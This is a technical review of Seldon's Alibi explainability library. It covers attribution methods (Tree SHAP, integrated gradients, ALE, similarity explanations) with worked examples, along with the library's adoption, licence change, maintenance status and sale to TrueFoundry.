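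For models built from decision trees, Seldon recommends Tree SHAP, which computes the scores from the trees' branches without sampling sets of features. Suppose a tree scores loan applications. It returns 0.1 if income is low. If income is high, it returns 0.5 when debt is high and 0.9 when debt is low. An applicant with a high income and low debt scores 0.9, while a reference applicant with a low income and high debt scores 0.1. The explainer has to split this difference of 0.8 into a share for income and a share for debt.

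Kernel SHAP would build hybrid applicants with some values from the applicant and the rest from the reference. Many of these hybrids end up at the same leaf, so Tree SHAP visits each leaf once. It gives credit to the features whose values must come from the applicant for a hybrid to reach that leaf, and subtracts credit from those whose values must come from the reference.

| Leaf | What leads there | Income | Debt |
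|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | applicant's income, applicant's debt | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| 0.5 | applicant's income, reference's debt | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | reference's income, any debt | −0.10 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.60 | 0.20 |

These are the exact Shapley values for this reference, and averaging over many references gives the final scores. Seldon's *TreeSHAP* gives a running time proportional to the number of trees, the number of background rows, the number of leaves per tree and the tree depth. For 100 trees, each with 32 leaves and a depth of five, this means about 16,000 steps per background row, regardless of the number of features.

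The library also offers a path-dependent version that needs no background data. When a feature is missing, this version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one. If 70% went to a leaf worth 0.2 and 30% to one worth 0.9, it returns 0.41. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the original paper presented both algorithms without proving mathematically that they are correct.

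The two versions differ in how they treat missing features. If the explainer fills in a missing weight with values typical for the person's height, a feature that the model doesn't use can get credit because it correlates with one that the model does use. Drawing the weight independently of height avoids this problem, but some of the resulting hybrids describe people who couldn't exist. The version with background data draws missing values independently, as Kernel SHAP does in practice.

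### One function, two answers

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both obey the sum rule, but they can give different scores. Suppose $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, so each method's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ must sum to 1.

For integrated gradients, the straight line passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2^2 = \alpha^2$, and the gradient for $x_2$ is $2x_1x_2 = 2\alpha^2$, so

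$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

For Shapley values, the features switch from 0 to 1 one at a time. Whichever goes first changes nothing, because the other is still 0 and the product stays at 0. Whichever goes second raises the output to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

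Integrated gradients give $x_2$ more credit because the output responds more strongly to it along the path from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values use only the outputs at the corners, where each feature has either its baseline or its input value. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with an input of $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first number, and Shapley values split it equally. The researchers call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

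The usual defence of integrated gradients is that it follows from axioms, meaning properties that any good attribution should have. Besides the sum rule, these include giving no credit to a feature the model ignores, and giving the same scores to two networks that compute the same function. *Interpretability*, a forum post supporting the method, stresses these properties and how little computation it needs, but also notes that no attribution method is generally accepted. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients satisfies the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then prove that, for each of four sets of axioms, integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies it. This supports integrated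 gradients for someone who accepts one of those sets, but someone who prefers the Shapley split can reject an axiom.

For tree models, Tree SHAP can help explain such a disagreement by splitting the scores into main effects and interactions between pairs of features. The same calculation, done by hand for $x_1x_2^2$, gives main effects of zero and assigns the entire change to the pair, because neither feature changes the output on its own here. Any division of the change between the two features is therefore a convention.

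### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) show how predictions change with one feature across a whole dataset. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed them as a replacement for partial dependence plots. The estimate for feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n(k)} \sum_{i:\,x_{i,j}\in N(k)} \big[f(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j})\big] - c,$$

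where $N(k)$ is the bin from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, $n(k)$ is the number of rows in it, $k(x)$ is the bin that contains $x$, and $x_{i,\setminus j}$ stands for the other features of row $i$. Suppose a model predicts daily bike rentals, and the dataset has four days:

1. **Binning.** The explainer divides temperature into two bins, 0–10 °C and 10–20 °C, with two days in each.
2. **Averaging differences.** For each day in the first bin, it sets the temperature to 0 °C and then to 10 °C, leaving everything else alone. Predicted rentals rise by 100 on one day and 140 on the other, an average of 120. In the second bin, moving from 10 °C to 20 °C adds 50 and 70, an average of 60.
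3. **Accumulating.** The curve starts at 0, reaches 120 at 10 °C and 180 at 20 °C.
4. **Centring.** Apley's formula counts each day at the upper edge of its bin, so the mean is 150. Subtracting it gives −150, −30 and +30.

The curve rises more steeply in the first bin, so warmth matters more to this model on cold days.

Partial dependence would instead set all four days to 20 °C and average the predictions. If one of them was a snowy day in January, the model must predict rentals for a snowy day at 20 °C, a combination absent from its training data. Seldon's *ALE* illustrates the same problem with height and weight, where partial dependence combines each height with every weight in the data. ALE moves each row only to the edges of its own bin, so the altered rows stay close to real ones as long as the bins are narrow.

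Averaging the model's predictions for real days at about 20 °C would produce a curve that mixes the effects of temperature and sunshine, because those days also have more sunshine. Taking differences within each row removes the effect of sunshine. For $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, the difference between two values of $x_1$ is $(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$, so $x_2$ cancels out.

Apley tested this function on 200 points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ were almost equal. A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted the data closely, but its partial dependence curves were badly wrong at low values because they relied on regions with no data. The ALE curves stayed close to the true line and parabola. Apley then added noise, trained neural networks on 50 new datasets, and got accurate ALE curves every time, while many partial dependence curves were useless. The test suits ALE because the true function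 has no interaction between the features, but it isolates the effect of correlation well.

ALE also takes less computation, because it needs two predictions per row, while partial dependence needs one per row for every point on the curve. For the 30,162 people in Apley's census example and a curve with 50 points, ALE needs about 60,000 predictions and partial dependence about 1.5 million.

Interactions between features are harder to interpret. For $f = x_1x_2$ with correlated features, ALE shows a curve for $x_1$, while partial dependence shows a flat line. Apley doesn't think either is clearly right, and recommends looking at the joint effect of the two features. Alibi implements ALE only for single features, so users must use partial dependence for pairs, which brings back the unrealistic rows. For ALE, Alibi requires at least four rows per bin by default. Fewer rows make the averages noisy,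 while wide bins blur the curve and move rows further from their original values.

### Similarity explanations

A similarity explanation justifies a prediction with training examples: the model labels this picture a cat because it treats it like certain pictures of cats. To measure what the model treats as alike, the explainer asks how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce its error on each example. Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss (the training error) on example $z$ with respect to the parameters. If two examples have gradients in the same direction, a training step that helps with one also helps with the other. Seldon's *Similarity* gives two symmetric ways to compare them:

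$$k_{\mathrm{dot}}(z,z') = g(z)\cdot g(z'), \qquad k_{\cos}(z,z') = \frac{g(z)\cdot g(z')}{\|g(z)\|\,\|g(z')\|}.$$

The cosine ignores the length of the gradients. Suppose the input's gradient is $(1, 0)$, and two training examples have gradients $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(5, 10)$. The first points almost the same way as the input's gradient, and its cosine is 0.99, against 0.45 for the second. But the dot product is 0.9 for the first and 5 for the second, so ranking by dot product wrongly puts the second example first because its gradient is longer.

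Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) that this happens often. They used six datasets of images, text and tables, and repeated each test ten times with 500 inputs. One test checked whether the most similar training example belonged to the class that the model predicted. In another, they randomly merged the classes into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class as the input. The table gives average success rates.

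| Comparison | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, cosine | 99.6% | 75.3% |
| Gradients, dot product | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Influence functions | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Last hidden layer, cosine | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Raw inputs, cosine | 66.9% | 62.1% |

The dot product repeatedly selected a few training examples with very long gradients, whatever the input. Influence functions had the same weakness, although they are meant to estimate the effect of removing an example, which these tests don't measure. Hanawa and colleagues also compared each trained model with an untrained one. Similarity between raw inputs failed this check because it doesn't depend on the model, while the other four comparisons in the table passed.

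Seldon's documentation mentions the failure of the dot product, but Seldon still made it the default. Anyone using this explainer should set `sim_fn='grad_cos'`.

Even the cosine's 99.6% needs careful interpretation, because the gradient depends on the label, and Hanawa and colleagues show that in a simple linear classifier this alone favours examples of the same class. For a new input, the explainer uses the model's own prediction as the label. When the model mistakes a dog for a cat, the explainer will therefore tend to return pictures of cats, which may make the mistake look convincing. Storing the gradients in advance also takes a lot of memory, about 200 gigabytes for 50,000 examples and a million parameters at four bytes per number.

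### How far to trust an attribution

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of method. In the example $f = x_1x_2^2$, integrated gradients and Shapley values differ when the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but both give all the credit to $x_1$ when it is $(0, 1)$ and to $x_2$ when it is $(1, 0)$.

By default, Alibi's integrated gradients use a baseline of zeros, which for most images means black. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for MNIST* notes that black areas then always get a score of zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline. For a model that tells night from day, the dark pixels probably matter most, but the default baseline gives them scores at or near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that carries no signal. Such a baseline is easier to find for a picture than for a loan application, where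 zero income is a strong signal.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas made of separate terms, calculated what each term contributed, and compared this with the explainers' scores. SHAP did best, but every explainer got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models with the same additive structure on four real datasets. On the tabular datasets, SHAP's error (the cosine distance from the true contributions, where 0 is perfect) was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. On images of digits, SHAP's error rose to 0.049.

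These are good results for SHAP, though ordinary neural networks contain more interactions than the test models. The test also doesn't settle the earlier disagreement, because Carmichael and Scheirer add up the explainer's scores for both features in a two-feature term before comparing. For $x_1x_2^2$, they would accept 1/3 and 2/3 as readily as 1/2 and 1/2.

These problems can arise by accident, but a dishonest developer can also exploit them. Carmichael and Scheirer cite four studies on fooling explainers of this type. Kernel SHAP can be fooled because many of its altered rows look unlike real data. A developer could build a model to detect those rows and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants, and the explanation would mostly describe the model's behaviour on the altered rows. An auditor who receives only SHAP scores from the company should therefore ask for access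 to the model.

Attributions can mislead even when the model isn't designed to deceive and the calculation is exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) covers methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that obey the sum rule and are linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores. It proves that for any score and any local behaviour, some model in a sufficiently flexible class has both. Suppose two models each give an applicant with £10,000 in savings a score 0.6 higher than one with none. In one model, the score keeps rising with more savings, while in the other it peaks at £8,000 and is already falling at £10,000. If savings are the only feature that differs from the baseline, the attribution is 0.6 in both cases. Someone who reads it as advice to save more will be right about the first model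 and wrong about the second, and using the attribution alone to tell which is no better than guessing at random.

The theorem doesn't show that such models are common, and any summary of a model will fit more than one model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a more pessimistic result for simple functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It proposes scoring groups of features together instead. Alibi's Kernel SHAP accepts groups, so users could group correlated columns as well as the columns of one category, but the paper's result for learned groups doesn't necessarily apply to groups chosen by hand.

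A direct test answers the applicant's question about savings better than any attribution. The bank can raise the savings figure in the application, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the model's score goes up.

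## Use, licence and upkeep

### How much people use it

Alibi has a modest following by the public counts, none of which shows how many organisations rely on it. Ecosyste.ms' *alibi*, a page from a service that indexes open-source packages, has these figures for early September 2025:

| Measure | Count | What it shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 2,551 | people bookmarked the project | whether they ever installed it |
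| PyPI downloads in one month | 13,482 | people or machines still install it | the number of users, since an automated build may download it on every run |
| Public repositories that depend on it | 116 | developers built other code on it | private company code, or whether those projects are still active |
| Published packages that depend on it | 8 | some of that code reached other users | how many people use those packages |

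Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,307 GitHub stars in May 2024, a month after the latest release. The project gained 244 more over the next 15 months, or about 16 a month. SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, lists a later count of 2,648 on its page *alibi by SeldonIO*. People kept finding the library after Seldon stopped releasing new versions, but starring a project takes little effort, and people don't have to remove their stars if they stop using it.

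The best-documented uses are inside software for serving models. According to Seldon's *Explainers*, the company's Enterprise Platform uses Alibi to provide explanations, and KServe depended on it until 2024. Seldon (2024) described its Alibi projects as widely used with models running on Seldon Core, and said companies had deployed over 10 million models with its help. That number includes models without an explainer, and Seldon didn't name a company that used Alibi. PayPal, Johnson & Johnson, Audi and Experian were Seldon customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026), but they may have bought only the serving software.

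### Rival packages

In the 2021 comparison by Klaise and colleagues, Alibi has seven marks out of seven, AIX360 six, InterpretML three, and Captum and iNNvestigate two each. AIX360 was one mark behind even though Alibi's developers chose the columns. The table leaves out shap, the obvious alternative for anyone who wants only Shapley values.

Klaise and colleagues included only libraries with some development activity in the previous 12 months. Alibi might not meet that criterion today, since SourcePulse dates its last commit to about a year before November 2026. The deployment column in their table is also somewhat less relevant now that KServe no longer depends on Alibi.

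Which package to choose now depends mostly on the model and the question:

- **AIX360** came closest to Alibi's breadth in 2021. Its developers include Dhurandhar and Chen, who invented the contrastive method that Alibi also offers.
- **Captum** is built for PyTorch, and it has the integrated gradients that Alibi offers only for TensorFlow. In 2021 Seldon reworked its own version to follow Captum's more closely.
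- **InterpretML** also provides models that people can read directly, while Alibi only explains models after training. It had about 7,000 stars on SourcePulse in November 2026, and its developers had updated it the day before.
- **shap** gives direct access to the code behind Alibi's Kernel SHAP, without Alibi's grouping of category columns or its standard output format.

The strongest remaining reason to choose Alibi is that it offers anchors, similarity explanations and several kinds of counterfactual through one interface. A team that needs only one of the more common methods can get it from a more recently updated package.

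### The licence change

Seldon first published Alibi under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the required notices. On 22 January 2024 it moved all future releases of Alibi Explain, its sister library Alibi Detect and both versions of Seldon Core to the Business Source License 1.1 (BSL). The BSL, created by the database company MariaDB, is a source-available licence that lets anyone read the code but limits who can use it freely. Seldon kept MLServer, its entry-level server, under the Apache licence.

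Seldon argued that its projects had become worth more than the old licence and prices reflected. It said it also wanted more control over how others made money from them and less risk of competitors profiting from its work. It presented the change as a renewed commitment to "open core", a business model in which a company gives away a basic product and charges for more advanced ones. By that description, Alibi had moved from the free products to the paid ones. Seldon stopped calling Alibi open source, although the Enterprise Platform's documentation still describes it that way.

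According to Seldon's *Licensing FAQs*, the new terms let anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, but changed versions stay under the BSL. Use is free for development, testing and staging. Production use requires a paid licence, which doesn't allow a customer to build Alibi into a product for sale without a separate agreement.

Seldon counts any model outside development, testing or staging as in production, and tells users that they need a subscription to "use Alibi on models in production". If an analyst at a bank runs version 0.9.6 on a laptop to find out why the bank's live credit model rejected someone, the bank would therefore seem to need a licence, even though the analyst hasn't deployed anything. This matters more for an explanation library than for most software, because the decisions that people most want explained come from live models.

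Non-profit educational institutions are exempt. A university may use Alibi on a live model, such as one that flags students who may drop out, as long as it doesn't sell the software or include it in anything it sells. The exception doesn't mention hospitals, charities or public authorities, so a non-profit clinic would have to pay unless it also counts as an educational institution.

Each version becomes Apache-licensed four years after its release. Version 0.9.5, the first under the BSL, does so on 22 January 2028, and 0.9.6 on 18 April 2028. The standard text, in the SPDX licence catalogue's *Business Source License 1.1*, also sets a limit at the fourth anniversary of a version's first public release. Seldon's *License* for Core 1, which changed on the same day as Alibi's, has the same four-year term and exception for education. The FAQ is only a summary, so a company should read the licence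 file that comes with the version it installs.

### The last Apache version

Version 0.9.4, released on 7 July 2023, is the last version under the Apache licence. The announcement limits the licence change to future releases, so companies may still run 0.9.4 in production, modify it and sell products that contain it. Seldon's FAQ has only placeholder text where it should explain what the change means for people who already had the software under the old licence.

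Companies also lose very little by using 0.9.4. Seldon added its last new explanation methods in 0.9.0, so 0.9.4 has all thirteen. Version 0.9.5 fixed an import error that appeared when Ray was missing, a plotting function broken by a newer version of Matplotlib, and a data-type problem in anchors for text. It also allowed newer versions of several other packages. For most companies, 0.9.4 is the sensible choice unless they need one of those fixes.

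The catch is that Seldon kept the package name. The usual command, `pip install alibi`, fetches the newest version that fits, which is normally 0.9.6 and therefore under the BSL. A company that wants the Apache version has to ask for it:

```
pip install "alibi==0.9.4"
```

Running Alibi 0.9.6 on a live model requires a paid licence, so SourcePulse's listing of the library as compatible with commercial use is wrong in that case.

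### Releases since 2024

Seldon made five releases in 2023 and two in 2024. In late November 2026, the latest version on Seldon's package page was still 0.9.6, released on 18 April 2024. This small release removed a direct dependency on Pydantic, a package for checking data, and allowed a newer version of Numba, which speeds up numerical code.

Work on the repository also slowed. In August 2025 the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated check of open-source projects, gave Alibi 0 out of 10 for maintenance because it found no commits or issue activity in the previous 90 days. The repository received a change on 4 September 2025, and Seldon hadn't archived it, which is the usual way to mark a project as finished. A later SourcePulse page shows no new issues or pull requests (proposed code changes) in the preceding 30 days.

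The same Scorecard found no known unfixed vulnerabilities. It also found no security policy, so users have no published instructions for reporting a flaw.

Few people outside Seldon could take over maintenance. Klaise made 333 (57%) of the 581 commits that Ecosyste.ms counted up to about 2023, and an automated tool that proposes dependency updates made 46. Seldon's *Update contributing.md re. license changes and add contributor summary* lists 13 outside contributions from before the licence change. The BSL gives volunteers less reason to maintain the library now, because they couldn't freely use their own improved version in production until 2028. They could start from 0.9.4 instead, but they would have to redo the later fixes.

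### When old dependencies get in the way

In a February 2021 release, Seldon began setting upper limits on the versions of other Python packages that Alibi Explain accepts. It also repaired anchors for text, which had stopped working when version 3.0 of spaCy, a language-processing package, changed how it loaded some of its data. Upper limits prevent this kind of breakage by keeping new versions out until someone has tested them.

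Alibi sets upper limits on the versions of the packages it uses, which works only while someone keeps raising them. Version 0.9.6 accepts TensorFlow below 2.15, shap below 0.44, Numba below 0.60 and Pillow, an image package, below 11. If another package in a project needs TensorFlow 2.16, no version satisfies both, and the installation either fails or leaves one of the two packages with a version it doesn't support. Alibi's listed Python versions stop at 3.11, although Python 3.12 came out in October 2023, before Alibi's last two releases.

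White and Guha (2025), in *Component Based Quantum Machine Learning Explainability*, planned to use Alibi to compute accumulated local effects for separate parts of a quantum classifier trained on diabetes data. They dropped Alibi because it lacked updates and its older versions of NumPy and SQLite conflicted with the rest of their software. Their replacement, skexplain, had less documentation and expected a model object with a `predict` method. They were measuring how similar two quantum states were and had no ordinary model to pass in, so they had to write a stand-in with that method. Alibi accepts a plain function, which would have suited them better. They used shap directly for the Shapley values.

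This is one project with unusual software, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. But they should become more common as newer versions of other packages come out. A team can work around them by installing Alibi in a separate environment, with old versions of its dependencies, and letting it query the model over a network, as Seldon's production systems did. That works for black-box methods, but white-box methods still can't explain a model that needs a recent version of TensorFlow.

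### The PyTorch goal

In 2021 Klaise and colleagues said a key goal was equal support for PyTorch "in the near future". The current method table still marks four methods as TensorFlow-specific: contrastive explanations, basic counterfactuals, prototype counterfactuals and integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients cannot be used with PyTorch networks at all. The other three methods can treat a PyTorch network as a plain prediction function, but must then estimate its gradients from many extra predictions. PyTorch could supply the exact gradient in one backward pass, so the extra predictions are needed because of Alibi's code, not the model.

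Seldon supported both frameworks in two of the methods it added later, but it didn't convert the four older ones. In January 2023 it removed the public roadmap from the documentation because the page was out of date.

### Classifications and numbers, not written answers

Every explainer in the library needs a model that returns a class or a number. Some accept text, so Alibi can show which words led a classifier to label a review as positive. It has no method for explaining why a language model wrote a particular paragraph.

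A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a fixed list, so each choice is a classification. With some effort, a user could therefore apply integrated gradients to a single word if the model ran in TensorFlow. A 200-word answer would produce at least 200 sets of scores, each about one word given all the words before it. These scores wouldn't explain why the model recommended one treatment over another, because the recommendation is spread over many words and could have been phrased in many ways. Counterfactuals have a similar problem, because the search has to detect when the prediction has changed, and two answers can differ in every word and still mean the same thing.

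Companies still use many models within Alibi's scope. Bajaj (2026), announcing the purchase of Seldon's business in *TrueFoundry + Seldon*, describes firms that run fraud detection, churn prediction (which customers are about to leave) and recommendations alongside newer systems that act on their own. Fraud and churn models return a class or a score, which is what Alibi was built to explain.

### The sale to TrueFoundry

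TrueFoundry, which sells software for running and supervising AI systems, announced its purchase of Seldon on 24 June 2026. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that the price was undisclosed and that Seldon had raised around $33 million from investors since 2014. It also reported that TrueFoundry had bought the whole company, Seldon Technologies Ltd. A month later Bajaj, TrueFoundry's chief executive, wrote that TrueFoundry had acquired Seldon's "business and customers".

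The difference in wording could matter for Alibi. The buyer of a company gets everything it owns, including the copyright in its code, while the buyer of a business gets only what the contract lists, and the rest can stay with the old company. Neither SiliconANGLE's report nor Bajaj's post mentions Alibi. Bajaj promises existing customers continued support while they move to TrueFoundry's platform, and SiliconANGLE singles out Seldon Core as the technology TrueFoundry gains. An explanation library could fit into that platform, but TrueFoundry hasn't announced one.

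The sale has changed little for existing users so far. The package is still on PyPI, and Seldon's *Getting Started* still has installation instructions, though they list Python 3.7 as the minimum version and Seldon dropped support for it in 2023. The sale shouldn't affect the move to the Apache licence in 2028, because the licence under which Seldon released the code includes that commitment.

A company that wants to use 0.9.6 in production needs a paid licence from whoever now holds the rights. It should get that party to confirm its ownership in writing, and ask whether the fee includes any fixes. If the fee doesn't include fixes, the company would be paying for the same thirteen methods it can use for free in 0.9.4.
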